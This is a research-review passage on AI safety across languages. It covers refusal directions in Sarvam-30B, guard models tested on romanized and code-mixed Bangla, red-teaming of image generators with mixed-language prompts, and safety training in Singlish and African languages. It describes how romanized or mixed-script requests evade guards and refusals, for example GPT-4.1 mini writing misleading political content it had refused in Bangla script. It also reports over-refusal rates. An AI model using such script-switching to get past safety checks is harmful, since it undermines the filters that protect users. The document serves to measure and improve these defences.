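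The distinction between recognition and refusal seems to hold in somewhat larger models. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, tested Sarvam-30B in English and five Indian languages. This Indian model has 30 billion parameters and reasons before it answers. It is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token through a few of many specialized sub-networks. In its middle layers, the harmfulness directions for English and the Indian languages were almost parallel, with a cosine similarity of 0.90, where 1 means identical directions.

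The change in activations that produced a refusal came much later and pointed in an unrelated direction. By the last layer, the experts most associated with harm in English were almost entirely different from those in the Indian languages. Kompella and Mahajan propose this difference as a cause of the safety gap.

Adding the harmfulness direction at every step of the answer made the model refuse 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered and only 4% of harmless ones. A random direction of the same size restored refusal on about 13% of the harmful requests. A second model of this size, Qwen3-30B-A3B, also had a safety gap, complying with 28% of harmful requests in the Indian languages and 7% in English. The experiments did not include romanized or mixed text, and the results relied mainly on an automatic judge.

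In the study by Li and colleagues, which used altered spellings, reasoning helped the small Qwen 3 model. But reasoning did not close the gap between languages in Sarvam-30B, even though that model reasoned almost entirely in Latin letters, apparently in English, when the request was in an Indian language.

For the largest commercial models, the only evidence is behavioural, and it is mixed. GPT-5.4-mini refused nearly all of Zhou and colleagues' mixed-language requests, while the commercial models that Nawal and colleagues tested did much worse in Igbo than in English. Both results are compatible with an activation failure that developers can train away, and that some have trained away for the languages they test. The companies could check this by running the same probes on their own models, using Hinglish and romanized requests that people actually typed.

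## Guard models on romanized and code-mixed text

A guard model checks users' messages, the main model's answers or both, so it has to handle the same written forms as the model it protects. How well it handles them depends on its training and on how its developers balance missing harmful text against flagging harmless text.

### What a guard outputs

Many current guards are language models fine-tuned to classify text instead of answering it. *SEALGuard* (Shan and Yang, 2025) describes one that covers English and nine Southeast Asian languages. Software inserts the user's message into a template that states the task and lists categories of unsafe content. The guard reads this text and must output either "safe" or "unsafe" as its first token. If it outputs "unsafe", the message never reaches the main model.

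Behind the verdict is a number. The guard gives every possible first token a probability, so a developer can compute

score = P(unsafe) ÷ [P(unsafe) + P(safe)]

and flag a message when its score reaches a chosen *threshold*. Taking the more probable of the two words, as Shan and Yang do, amounts to a threshold of 0.5.

A guard can miss a harmful message or raise a false alarm on a harmless one, and the threshold trades one error against the other. Suppose that five harmful messages score 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.55 and 0.40, and five harmless ones score 0.60, 0.35, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05:

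| Threshold | Harmful messages missed | Harmless messages flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 0.7 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

No threshold removes both errors, because one harmless message scores higher than two of the harmful ones.

Now suppose that people send the same messages in romanized Hindi and the scores all come out about 0.2 lower. At a threshold of 0.5 the guard misses two harmful messages instead of one, but a threshold of 0.3 for romanized Hindi would restore the English result. If the scores of harmful and harmless messages instead run together, no threshold will help and the guard needs more training. To see which has happened, a tester needs both error rates. A simple way to combine them is

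separation = share of harmful messages flagged − share of harmless messages flagged,

which is 0 for a guard that flags at random and 100 percentage points for a perfect one.

A developer can also use a general chat model as a guard by giving it a list of labels and asking it to pick one. This needs no training, but the results can be poor. Shan and Yang measured the difference for the multilingual model they started from, using the F1 score:

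F1 = 2C ÷ (2C + A + M),

where C is the number of correct flags, A the number of false alarms and M the number of misses. On their own benchmark it scored 26% before they trained it as a guard and 98% afterwards. The same benchmark showed how unevenly existing guards cover languages. Meta's Llama Guard caught 59% of unsafe prompts in English and 50% in the Southeast Asian languages, and OpenAI's moderation service caught 60% and 29%.

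### The same prompts in three forms

The best test of guards on romanized text concerns Bangla (also called Bengali), which roughly 250 million people speak. Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *BanglaShield*, took 10,245 Bangla prompts from six existing collections and made a romanized and a code-mixed version of each. Here is part of one harmless prompt, which asks how to get help from a seller:

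| Form | Text |
| --- | --- |
| Bangla script | বিক্রেতার কাছে কীভাবে সহায়তা চাইব? |
| Romanized | Bikretar kache kibhabe sohayota chaibo? |
| Code-mixed | seller কাছে কীভাবে for চাইব? |

A translation model produced the romanized text. For the code-mixed text, a program replaced about 40% of the words with English, Hindi or Urdu words from a machine translation. Nobody checked the results by hand, and in the example the program wrongly replaced the Bangla word for "help" with "for".

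Every prompt has one of four labels: safe, offensive (insulting, but with no request for harmful help), harmful or severe. The test used 2,049 of the prompts, of which 1,351 had one of the three unsafe labels. Kabir and colleagues ran six general models as classifiers and three dedicated guards: Llama Guard 3, PolyGuard (17 languages) and IndicGuard (ten Indian languages and English). The table gives the percentage of unsafe prompts that each system passed as safe and the percentage of safe prompts that it flagged:

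| System | Missed, Bangla script | Missed, code-mixed | Missed, romanized | False alarms, Bangla script | False alarms, code-mixed | False alarms, romanized |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 47.4 | 47.3 | 49.1 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.2 | 46.8 | 60.7 | 0.6 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Command A+ | 49.2 | 57.9 | 87.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 51.8 | 55.5 | 61.2 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
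| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.8 | 37.7 | 54.4 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| TigerLLM (trained for Bangla) | 47.6 | 49.6 | 67.4 | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3 | 60.1 | 51.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 19.8 |
| PolyGuard | 32.7 | 35.2 | 60.4 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| IndicGuard | 30.3 | 32.3 | 62.9 | 10.6 | 9.9 | 4.7 |

On average, the six general models let through 47.0% of the unsafe prompts in Bangla script, 49.1% when code-mixed and 63.4% when romanized. PolyGuard and IndicGuard missed about twice as many romanized prompts as prompts in Bangla script.

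Llama Guard 3 flagged about 5 points more of the unsafe prompts in romanized Bangla than in Bangla script, but nearly 19 points more of the safe ones, so it had mainly become more likely to flag romanized text of any kind. At least 16 of the safe prompts it flagged were complaints about products. IndicGuard flagged fewer of both the safe and the unsafe prompts. Separation, the gap between the flag rates for unsafe and safe prompts, fell from 42 to 28 points for Llama Guard 3, from 65 to 34 for PolyGuard and from 59 to 32 for IndicGuard. Gemma 4, a general model rather than a dedicated guard, lost less than two points and finished at 51.

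According to Kabir and colleagues, PolyGuard's training data contains no Bangla. Yet in Bangla script it missed only slightly more harmful text than IndicGuard, which was built for the language, and raised far fewer false alarms. Its training in other languages evidently helped with Bangla in its own script, but much less with the same words in Latin letters.

#### How far to trust the percentages

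The miss rates in Bangla script, the baseline for all these comparisons, are high partly because of how the prompts were labeled. Kabir and colleagues labeled whole categories of the source collections instead of individual prompts. For example, every prompt in one collection's "Mental Health" category counts as harmful, so a classifier that passes a sad person's question could be scored as missing harm. The general models received the names of the four labels but no definitions.

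The "offensive" label causes a different problem. The paper counts a guard as correct when it flags an offensive prompt, but says elsewhere that such a prompt should normally get a useful answer. PolyGuard and IndicGuard flagged more than 60% of the offensive prompts in Bangla script, so part of their apparent advantage is over-refusal. Romanization still has a large effect on the severe prompts alone, where the right label is least in doubt. PolyGuard caught 83.8% of them in Bangla script and 55.5% when romanized, and IndicGuard caught 83.6% and 48.5%. Llama Guard 3 caught about 63% either way.

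The false-alarm rates are even less reliable, because 576 of the 698 safe prompts are product complaints that a program turned into customer-service questions using a handful of templates. These are probably much easier to recognize as harmless than questions about medicines, self-defence or grief.

Kabir and colleagues tested code-mixing only with prompts written mostly in Bangla script, with Hindi and Urdu words in their own scripts. They did not test Bangla and English typed together in Latin letters, though many people write this way. Their results suggest that such text would cause trouble for guard models mainly because of the romanization, but an easy test would settle the question.

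### What a filter changes in practice

A missed prompt does harm only if the main model then answers it. Kabir and colleagues therefore had the six general models answer the unsafe prompts, and calculated how often a harmful or severe prompt would get past each filter and receive a compliant answer. The table shows averages over the six models, in percent:

| Filter | Bangla script | Code-mixed | Romanized |
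| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.8 | 36.6 | 34.0 |
| The model's own classification | 30.2 | 30.5 | 29.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 27.5 | 27.8 | 19.3 |
| PolyGuard | 19.6 | 19.2 | 22.5 |
| IndicGuard | 16.5 | 16.6 | 22.6 |

Without a filter, romanization hardly changed average compliance, because increases in some models offset decreases in others. Four models complied more often when the prompts were romanized, with GPT-4.1 mini rising from 44.2% to 53.0%. It once wrote a misleading script about a political candidate after refusing the same request in Bangla script. Command A+ and TigerLLM complied much less often, probably because they couldn't read the text, since they also stopped giving useful answers to most of the romanized prompts that should have been answered.

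Asking a model to screen its own input removed only about five points, because the model mostly passed the prompts it would go on to answer. Dedicated guard models removed more. Llama Guard 3 had the best figure for romanized text, but it also flagged a fifth of the safe prompts.

The rates in this table are rough estimates. Two AI judges agreed on whether an answer complied in only 48.2% of cases, so a third model decided most of them. On a graded scale, between 5% and 22% of the answers gave material or directly usable help, well below the 36% in the first row. The comparisons between filters are more reliable because every filter screened the same answers.

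### A small classifier trained on all three forms

Kabir and colleagues also trained their own guard, which shares the paper's name. It is an *encoder*, a model that reads a text and outputs a probability for each label without generating text. It has 237 million parameters, less than a hundredth as many as Gemma 4. The team started from MuRIL, whose pretraining included Indian-language text in Latin letters, and trained it on 7,172 of the prompts in all three forms.

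They report that its *macro-F1*, the average of the F1 scores for the four labels, was 87.8 in Bangla script, 88.3 on code-mixed text and 84.4 on romanized text. The best general model on each form scored between 41.6 and 43.9. The guard model let through at most 1% of the unsafe prompts in any form.

They also trained versions on one form at a time, which says more about the cause of the gaps:

| Tested on | Trained on Bangla script | Trained on code-mixed | Trained on romanized | Trained on all three |
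| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bangla script | 87.2 | 81.2 | 44.7 | 87.8 |
| Code-mixed | 76.3 | 85.9 | 34.6 | 88.3 |
| Romanized | 39.4 | 42.9 | 80.2 | 84.4 |

The encoder scored 80.2 on romanized Bangla after training on it, so it could learn to classify such text. But what it learned from Bangla script hardly transferred to romanized text, even though its pretraining had included some. Mismatched generalization predicts this pattern. So a developer can't assume that safety examples in one script cover the other. Covering both took Kabir and colleagues very little work, because a program can romanize existing examples and the labels stay the same.

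The headline scores are probably much higher than the classifier would achieve on real messages. Its training and test prompts come from the same six collections, were labeled by the same rules, and were romanized and mixed by the same programs. A model can do well on such a test partly by recognizing which collection a prompt came from, because all the test prompts from three of the collections are unsafe and all the shop complaints are safe. The general models had no chance to learn these patterns, so the gap of more than 40 points between them and the encoder compares a model trained on this kind of data with models that were not.

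The classifier's published F1 score for the safe label and its miss rate imply that it wrongly flagged about 17 of the 698 safe prompts in Bangla script and about 23 when they were romanized. It labelled every shop complaint correctly, so all these errors fell on the other 122 safe prompts, the only ones that resemble what people might ask a chatbot. The false-alarm rate on those 122 was therefore roughly 14% in Bangla script and 19% in Latin letters. Kabir and colleagues trained the model once, so some of the difference between the two forms may be chance.

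### One local word in an English sentence

A second test used prompts that people wrote. In *Going PLACES* (Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026), students at four universities in Ghana, Nigeria and the Indian states of Karnataka and Punjab looked for prompts that made image generators produce harmful pictures. They could write in any language, and they submitted about 26,000 pairs of prompt and picture. Many of the prompts mix a local language with English.

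Rastogi and colleagues ran the mixed prompts through two text filters, Google's ShieldGemma and the Perspective toxicity classifier, then machine-translated the foreign words into English and ran them again. The table gives the percentage of all the mixed prompts that fell into each group:

| Filter | Flagged in both versions | Flagged only in English | Flagged only when mixed | Flagged in neither |
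| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ShieldGemma | 3.33 | 2.13 | 1.57 | 92.97 |
| Perspective | 15.66 | 5.27 | 4.97 | 74.10 |

They conclude that mixed prompts can get around filters. When the prompts were mixed, ShieldGemma no longer flagged 39% of those it had flagged in English, and Perspective no longer flagged 25%. But each filter also flagged almost as many prompts only when they were mixed. In total, ShieldGemma flagged 5.5% of the prompts in English and 4.9% when mixed, and Perspective flagged 20.9% and 20.6%. Much of the change in which prompts were flagged looks like noise around the threshold. One prompt flagged only when mixed is a request for a picture of a man holding *igiya*, the Hausa word for rope.

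The effect is far smaller than in the Bangla test for several reasons. The figures of 2.13% and 5.27% are shares of all prompts, most of which neither filter would flag in any language, whereas Kabir and colleagues counted only prompts labeled unsafe. The published examples are English sentences with a single foreign word in Latin letters, so nearly all the text is readable to the filter. Rastogi and colleagues had also encouraged the students to write prompts with innocent-looking text and harm that appears only in the picture, which leaves a text filter little to detect. The comparison has no independent judgment of which prompts deserved a flag, so it shows how often a filter changed its answer but not which answer was right.

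### Consistent labels and correct labels

*Unseen Harm* (Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift, 2026), the Urdu study that found more consistent labels for Latin-script text, used the same kind of measure. Five general models each labelled social media posts as hateful, offensive or normal, then translated the posts into English and labelled their own translations. The study did not test any dedicated guard models.

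The models gave between 15.9% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 31.6% (Qwen 2.5, 7B) of posts a different label in English than in the original. The share labeled normal in the original but harmful in English was smaller, from 2.4% for GPT-4o to 9.9% for Qwen. GPT-4o changed 18.0% of its labels overall, mostly on posts that it flagged only in the original or that moved between hateful and offensive.

Translation quality also affects the results. On a sample of 125 posts, three of the models changed 19% to 25% of their labels when a free translation model supplied the English, but only 12% to 15% when Google Translate did. Some of the apparent weakness in Urdu therefore comes from differences between the original posts and their translations. The same caution applies to the PLACES comparison, which also relied on Google Translate.

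Kara-Isitt and colleagues call the more consistent labels in Latin script suggestive and propose that Roman Urdu shares more words and tokens with English than Urdu script does. The difference could also come from the data. Each form comes from a different collection, so the Latin-script posts may have been easier to label. If the mixed collection, which has emotion labels, contains few hateful posts, a model could also appear very consistent by labeling nearly everything normal in both versions.

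Consistency is also weak evidence of accuracy. All five models labelled as normal 1,216 posts that the original annotators had marked as hateful. Either the models missed a lot of hate in any form or many of the annotations are wrong. Kara-Isitt and colleagues have not yet checked which, though they found one post annotated as hateful that defended a religious minority. The Urdu result therefore doesn't contradict the Bangla one. In the Bangla test, where the prompts were identical apart from the script and each had a label to compare against, romanization made classification worse for almost every system.

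*Indi-RomCoM* reports accuracy, but the low toxicity scores of its 19 general models, mostly below 50%, are hard to interpret. The test has roughly equal numbers of toxic and harmless texts, so random guessing would do better. That suggests a problem with the format as well as with the models. The task asked for a label and a short explanation, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the expected label exactly. The expected labels and explanations were in mixed language, so a model that gave the right label in plain English may have been marked wrong.

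It is unclear whether the toxic texts were mixed. According to the paper's appendix, only the surrounding instructions and expected outputs varied, but its worked example shows an insult in Hinglish. Three different models also have identical scores in every column of the main results table, which suggests a copying error. The benchmark is reasonable evidence that models follow instructions less well in mixed text, but it shows little about whether a guard would miss harm there.

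Its instructions told each model to reply in the language and script of the request, but many still replied mainly in English. Llama 3.1 (8B) did so 99.7% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 36% of the time. A guard that checks answers could therefore often be reading English, its strongest language, even when the user had written Hinglish. Checking answers may be an easy way to cover written forms that the guard reads badly, but none of these studies tested this, and it would not help when the model does reply in Hinglish.

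### What the newest guards document

Developers usually describe a guard model's coverage by listing or counting languages, so buyers can't tell whether the model handles romanized or code-mixed text in those languages.

*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) is a guard that checks answers. Its multilingual training data consists of 1,055,192 responses in 17 languages from PolyGuardMix, the collection used to train PolyGuard, so any written form missing from PolyGuardMix is also missing from HaloGuard's multilingual data. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) notes that PolyGuard and CultureGuard, another multilingual guard, do not directly study romanized, code-mixed or regional Bangla. The HaloGuard paper also compares its training data with that of Shieldstral, an open guard trained on 54.1 million items, but describes Shieldstral's language coverage only as "multilingual".

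*IndicGuard* (2026) names its ten Indian languages and reports that the guard flagged none of the harmless questions in XSTest. Kabir and colleagues found that it flagged 10.6% of safe prompts in Bangla script. They had to run the guard in a slightly different configuration from the released one, which might explain a little of the difference. More likely, a clean score on one over-refusal test is weak evidence about false alarms on other text in another language.

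For *AprielGuard* (2025), the developers tested languages other than English by machine-translating their existing benchmarks. They say this introduces natural linguistic variation, but a translation program generally writes the standard form of a language. It won't drop the vowels from romanized Hindi or switch to English halfway through a sentence, so good scores on translated benchmarks are no evidence that a guard model can handle such text.

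A few guards are designed for the mixed and informal ways people write. *LionGuard 2* (2025) is a small classifier for Singapore, where everyday messages mix English with Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Its developers built it for code-mixed and noisy input, but describe its support for Tamil as partial. *BanglaVeilGuard* tests a guard that sorts prompts into three classes across six forms of Bangla, although Kabir and colleagues list the guard as described but not released. They also mention X-Guard (2025), which covers poorly supported languages and code-switched input.

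A developer who wants to use a general guard model on Hinglish, Arabizi or romanized Bangla still has to measure how often it misses harmful messages and how often it flags harmless ones, using messages from their own users. They may also need a separate threshold for each written form. Choosing a threshold requires both harmful and harmless messages, and public tests lack real harmless messages most of all.

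## Building mixed-form data for safety training and testing

Developers who want to train a model on several written forms, or only to measure how it handles them, need comparable messages in each form. They can get them in five main ways:

| Source of the text | What it controls | Main cost | What it distorts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collecting messages that people wrote | Very little | Permission, privacy checks and labelling | The forms differ in subject as well as spelling |
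| Paying speakers to write | Subject and written form | Wages, and exposure to upsetting material | People may write more carefully than they do in private |
| Having a language model rewrite prompts | Most of the meaning | Speakers' time to check the results | Tone, and where the switches fall |
| Replacing matched words | Meaning and the amount of mixing | Very little | Grammar |
| Romanizing with a program | Everything except the script | Very little | Spelling, which becomes too regular |

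Natural messages are therefore hard to compare across forms, while matched ones may be something that no one would type.

### Text from speakers

Natural text shows how people write, but it rarely takes the form of a request to a chatbot. Lim and colleagues trained a model on posts from Singaporean forums and had to put each post inside an instruction such as "Continue this conversation between two Singaporeans". The published instructions are mostly in standard English, so these prompts test how a model responds to Singlish content more than how it responds to requests in Singlish.

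Natural text also has no standard version to compare it with. Gupta and colleagues describe creating one by having a language model rewrite the code-mixed message in a single language, so the mixed half of the pair is still natural text.

Researchers who commission text from speakers can choose the subjects and get the same request in every form. For safety data, though, this means paying people to write harmful requests. *AfriGuard* used a model to write the prompts and speakers to check them, partly to limit how much disturbing material the speakers saw.

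### Text that software makes

Software can mix two languages by learning from many translated sentences which words correspond, then swapping some of them. Gupta and colleagues recommend limiting the swaps by part of speech and treating names separately. Without such limits and a check by hand, mistakes get through, as when "help" became "for" in the code-mixed Bangla prompts that Kabir and colleagues used.

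A developer who swaps words can set the amount of mixing exactly. One common measure is

switch-point fraction = switches between languages ÷ (number of words − 1).

The switch-point fraction is the share of word boundaries where the language changes. "aaj dinner mein kya banaun?" has four boundaries and switches before and after "dinner", so its fraction is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. Matching this fraction to that of real messages is sensible but doesn't make the text natural. "I bought a coche rojo" and "I bought a red coche" both have a fraction of 0.25, but only the first obeys Poplack's equivalence constraint, which allows switches only where the two languages share the same word order.

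Language models can write smoother text than a word-swapping program. A January 2026 study, *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?*, tested how natural it is. The researchers had GPT-5.2 mix 1,000 English trivia questions with each of 12 other languages, following four different instructions. Fluent speakers then rated all four versions of 100 questions from 1 to 5, without knowing which instruction had produced which. The last column gives the average score of 11 models that answered the questions, which was 16.9% on the English originals:

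| Instruction to GPT-5.2 | Naturalness | Accuracy of meaning | Models' score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Switch words at random, up to half | 3.53 | 4.27 | 14.5% |
| Switch naturally | 3.68 | 4.22 | 14.6% |
| Keep English grammar | 2.99 | 3.98 | 14.9% |
| Keep the other language's grammar | 3.88 | 4.45 | 14.4% |

The speakers preferred text with the other language as host, as in most real Hinglish. The models did half a point better on the version that speakers liked least. This difference is small, and it conflicts with Sheth and colleagues' finding that foreign words in English sentences hurt models more. Either way, a developer shouldn't choose test prompts by how well models perform on them.

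Some of the switches were ones speakers would not make. The Korean annotator objected to switches inside fixed phrases, such as "patch 노트" for "patch note", where a speaker would keep both words in one language. Spanish questions sounded wrong when they began like "In which año did", which combines English question grammar with a Spanish noun. GPT-5.2 also kept English date order in mostly Korean sentences, and the Hindi annotator found many outputs more polished than the English originals. The polish may be the worse fault for safety data, because people who are angry, frightened or joking don't write like that.

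Nine of the 12 languages had a single annotator, so the averages are more reliable than the score for any one language.

A model asked to rewrite harmful requests may refuse, a problem that doesn't arise with trivia questions. *AfriGuard* tried several models and found that safety mechanisms sometimes blocked sensitive subjects.

Gupta and colleagues advise generating a large amount of text and training only on the best of it, citing work in which a smaller, filtered set gave better results than the full one. One filter they suggest is perplexity, but Aswal and Jaiswal found that even harmless Hinglish spelled by ear has very high perplexity, so this filter could throw out the most realistic spellings.

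Automatic romanization produces more regular spelling than people use, and it can also lose meaning. In the January study, the Hindi annotator's average accuracy rating fell from 4.9 for text in Hindi script to 4.3 after GPT-5.2 romanized it, although changing the script shouldn't change what a sentence means. For Urdu, romanization raised the naturalness rating from 2.6 to 3.5.

### Designing a paired test

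Each test item should pair a harmful request with a harmless one on the same subject, such as a request for help forging an identity card and a question about how to apply for one. The tester writes both in every form under study. Speakers of the language then check that someone might really write each version and that it means the same as the others. If one version fails and nobody can fix it, the tester should drop the item from every form so that all the forms have the same questions.

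Pairing makes small tests more informative. Suppose a model refuses 30 of 200 harmful requests only in English and 10 only in Hinglish, and treats the other 160 the same in both. Its refusal rate is 10 percentage points lower in Hinglish. If the form made no difference, each of the 40 requests with different outcomes would be equally likely to be refused in either form, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur only about 0.2% of the time.

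The harmless twins reveal over-refusal and, as in the speech test by Ceccatelli and colleagues, help measure comprehension. To check whether the model understands the harmful requests, the tester can ask it in a separate conversation to restate each one in English.

If anyone trains on part of the data, all versions of an item must stay on the same side of the split between training and testing. Suppose that a developer has 100 requests in English and romanized Hindi, and randomly puts 160 of the 200 prompts into the training set and 40 into the test. About 80% of the test prompts will have their other version in the training set. A guard model might remember those requests and label 95% of them correctly in either form. On requests it has never seen, it gets 80% right in English and 60% in romanized Hindi. The test then reports

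English: 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 80 = 92%

Romanized Hindi: 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 60 = 88%.

| How the developer splits the prompts | English | Romanized Hindi | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both versions of a request on the same side | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| At random | 92% | 88% | 4 points |

The leak inflates both scores, but it inflates the romanized score more, which hides most of the gap. The leak gets worse as the number of forms per request grows, and with five forms, over 99% of the test prompts would have another version in the training set.

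A harmful request and its harmless twin should also go in the same split. A model trained on the harmful request may wrongly flag the twin in the test because the subject is the same, which would make the model look worse than it is.

### Safety training in Singlish

Lim and colleagues ran the fullest experiment on safety training for a nonstandard variety. They started with SEA-Lion v2.1, a version of Llama 3 (8B) adapted to Southeast Asian languages that had no explicit safety training. They collected toxic and harmless texts from a Singaporean forum and Singapore-based sections of Reddit, and wrote 21 instruction templates to turn them into prompts. For toxic prompts, the good examples were refusals written by GPT-4o and the bad examples were SEA-Lion's own answers. For harmless prompts, SEA-Lion's answers were the good examples. Each training run used 25,000 examples, half of them harmless.

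They compared fine-tuning on the good answers with two kinds of preference training. Both kinds use the quantity

r(y) = log [P_new(y) ÷ P_old(y)],

which measures how much more probable training has made an answer y. DPO needs a better and a worse answer to the same prompt, and minimizes

loss = −log σ(β × [r(better) − r(worse)]),

where σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply it responds. *Kahneman-Tversky optimization* (KTO) needs only single answers marked good or bad. It tries to raise

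σ(β × [r(y) − z]) for a good answer and σ(β × [z − r(y)]) for a bad one,

where z measures how far the model has moved from its starting point. In this study, DPO could learn only from the toxic prompts because they were the only ones with two answers, whereas KTO could also use the harmless ones.

The test had 12,500 toxic and 12,500 harmless prompts. LionGuard, a classifier for Singaporean text, judged whether answers were toxic, and a second classifier and a list of standard phrases identified refusals. All figures are percentages:

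| Training | Toxic answers to toxic prompts | Refusals of toxic prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50.5 | 9.3 | 0.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 9.8 | 98.5 | 1.2 |
| KTO | 5.5 | 76.5 | 3.4 |
| DPO | 7.4 | 92.7 | 69.4 |
| Fine-tuning, then KTO | 8.7 | 99.6 | 1.0 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 8.1 | 99.4 | 24.0 |
| Fine-tuning, then KTO on toxic prompts only | 8.4 | 99.3 | 30.6 |

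Ordinary fine-tuning produced most of the improvement. As the bottom row shows, KTO also over-refused when trained without harmless examples, which explains most of DPO's over-refusal. The harmless data therefore mattered more than the choice between DPO and KTO.

The abstract gives a 99% reduction in toxicity for the best model, but the fall from 50.5% to 8.7% is a reduction of 83%. The 99% seems to come from the refusal rate, which was 99.6%. Refusals and toxic answers add up to 108.3%, so at least 8.3% of the model's answers counted as both. If LionGuard flagged those answers only because the refusals repeated an offensive word, very few harmful answers remained and toxicity fell by more than 83%, but if the model apologized and then continued anyway, the 8.7% is right.

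The over-refusal figure of 1.0% is less reliable. Lim and colleagues found that ten of their 21 templates often drew harmful answers even with harmless texts, so they used those ten only in toxic prompts. A model could therefore learn to refuse any prompt that uses one of those templates. If each template is equally common, nearly half of the toxic prompts use one. Lim and colleagues also don't say whether all prompts made from one text stayed on the same side of the split. And the sample harmless texts are everyday chat, about a sunrise or military service, which is much easier to recognize as harmless than a safe question that sounds dangerous.

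Some of the toxic labels are debatable. One example is a remark that most Singaporeans prefer cheap things to good ones, made using a mildly insulting word for Singaporeans. A chatbot that refused to discuss it would annoy many people who write that way.

Fine-tuning followed by KTO lowered the score on an instruction-following test from 78.7 to 71.5, while scores on five other tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed or improved slightly. KTO alone did not lower the instruction-following score, so the loss came from fine-tuning. Lim and colleagues also propose a modified KTO that changes how z enters the formula to make training more stable. When this version was used after fine-tuning, the model had almost the same toxicity (8.5%) but refused 4.1% of harmless prompts.

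The safety gain did carry over to English. On a separate set of statements about minority groups, toxic answers fell from 19.5% to 5.9%. Lim and colleagues did not measure over-refusal on that set.

### Speaker-checked data for African languages

*AfriGuard*, from October 2026, covers Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and isiZulu. Its researchers checked the data at several stages:

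1. They defined ten categories of harm, drawing on experts in African AI policy as well as existing lists.
2. Grok 3 wrote realistic scenarios set in particular countries, and three people from each country judged whether they were plausible and culturally authentic.
3. Grok 3 wrote two harmful and two harmless prompts in English for each scenario. Three native speakers labelled each one.
4. Grok 3 wrote a refusal or a helpful answer to each prompt.
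5. Google Translate put everything into the African languages, and speakers corrected the results.

Each language has about 2,000 prompts, half of them for testing, and no test scenario appears in the training data. Because harmful and harmless prompts share a scenario, a model can't separate them by topic alone. But the prompts are corrected translations from English, and no step in the pipeline produces romanized Amharic or Hausa mixed with English.

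The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol score models' answers to these prompts on a scale from 0 to 100, both for safety and for the quality of the language:

| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
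| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

The best commercial model has almost no safety gap, but small open models have a very large one, though the judge comes from the same developer as the best model. The weaker models often failed to help because their answers were garbled or incomplete. The researchers call this *incidental non-assistance*, and it closely resembles the safety-by-failure that Malik and colleagues described.

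Training on the data helped, but unevenly. Fine-tuning Tiny Aya Earth, a small multilingual model, on prompts paired with refusals or helpful answers raised its F1 score for classifying prompts as harmful or harmless from 75.5% to 86.8% in the African languages. The same training improved AfriqueQwen3.5 (4B), a model adapted to African languages, mainly on the English translations, and made it worse at identifying the type of harm.

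The researchers also trained a guard model with 270 million parameters that competes with guards up to 30 times larger. The comparison makes it look stronger than it is, because ShieldGemma (9B) scored only 53.1% on a test where half the prompts are harmful, so random guessing gets about 50%. Still, a guard that small costs little to run, which may determine whether a local service uses one.

### A framework for India, and what developers report

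*Inspect India Evals* (2026), from India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, is a public testing framework built on the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect software. Its six tests cover school and university knowledge in 15 Indian languages and English, social bias including caste, Indian culture, refusal of harmful requests, resistance to jailbreaks, and questions about public digital services such as the Aadhaar identity system. The public-services test loosely follows the twin principle, as it includes both questions a model should answer, such as how to enrol, and requests it should refuse, such as help with forgery.

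The framework's refusal test has 50 harmful requests in English, Hindi, Tamil, Telugu and Bengali. All five models in the first trial refused every request, but each got only five, at most one per language. A model that refuses 80% of such requests would refuse all five about a third of the time. On the public-services test, Gemma 2 (27B) and Sarvam-M (24B) handled all five prompts correctly, while DeepSeek-R1 (14B) handled only one correctly. The reported score combines wrong refusals with wrong answers, so it doesn't show which kind of error DeepSeek-R1 made.

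The scoring also needs work. When simple keyword rules can't decide, Llama 3.1 (8B) acts as judge, but that model got only 26.2% on the framework's own multilingual knowledge test, about what guessing would give with four options. The reported scores on a combined fairness index are also inconsistent. The abstract gives Sarvam-M and Gemma 2 80% each, while the table gives 76.6% and 83.1%, respectively.

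Scorers for mixed-form tests need to recognize answers surrounded by extra text. In the trial, conversational and reasoning models put the answer letter inside a longer phrase in more than 40% of their Indian-language answers, so a scorer that accepted only a bare letter would have marked many correct answers wrong. The framework has rules to extract the letter, including from code-switched answers, but its questions are translations in each language's usual script, with no romanized or Hinglish set. Adding one would be fairly easy, since the software already separates the questions from the scoring.

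The leading developers publish summaries of their own safety tests. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and makes fewer unnecessary refusals. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than Anthropic's recent models. Anthropic also reports that Claude Opus 5 performed comparably to Opus 4.8 and refused few harmless requests.

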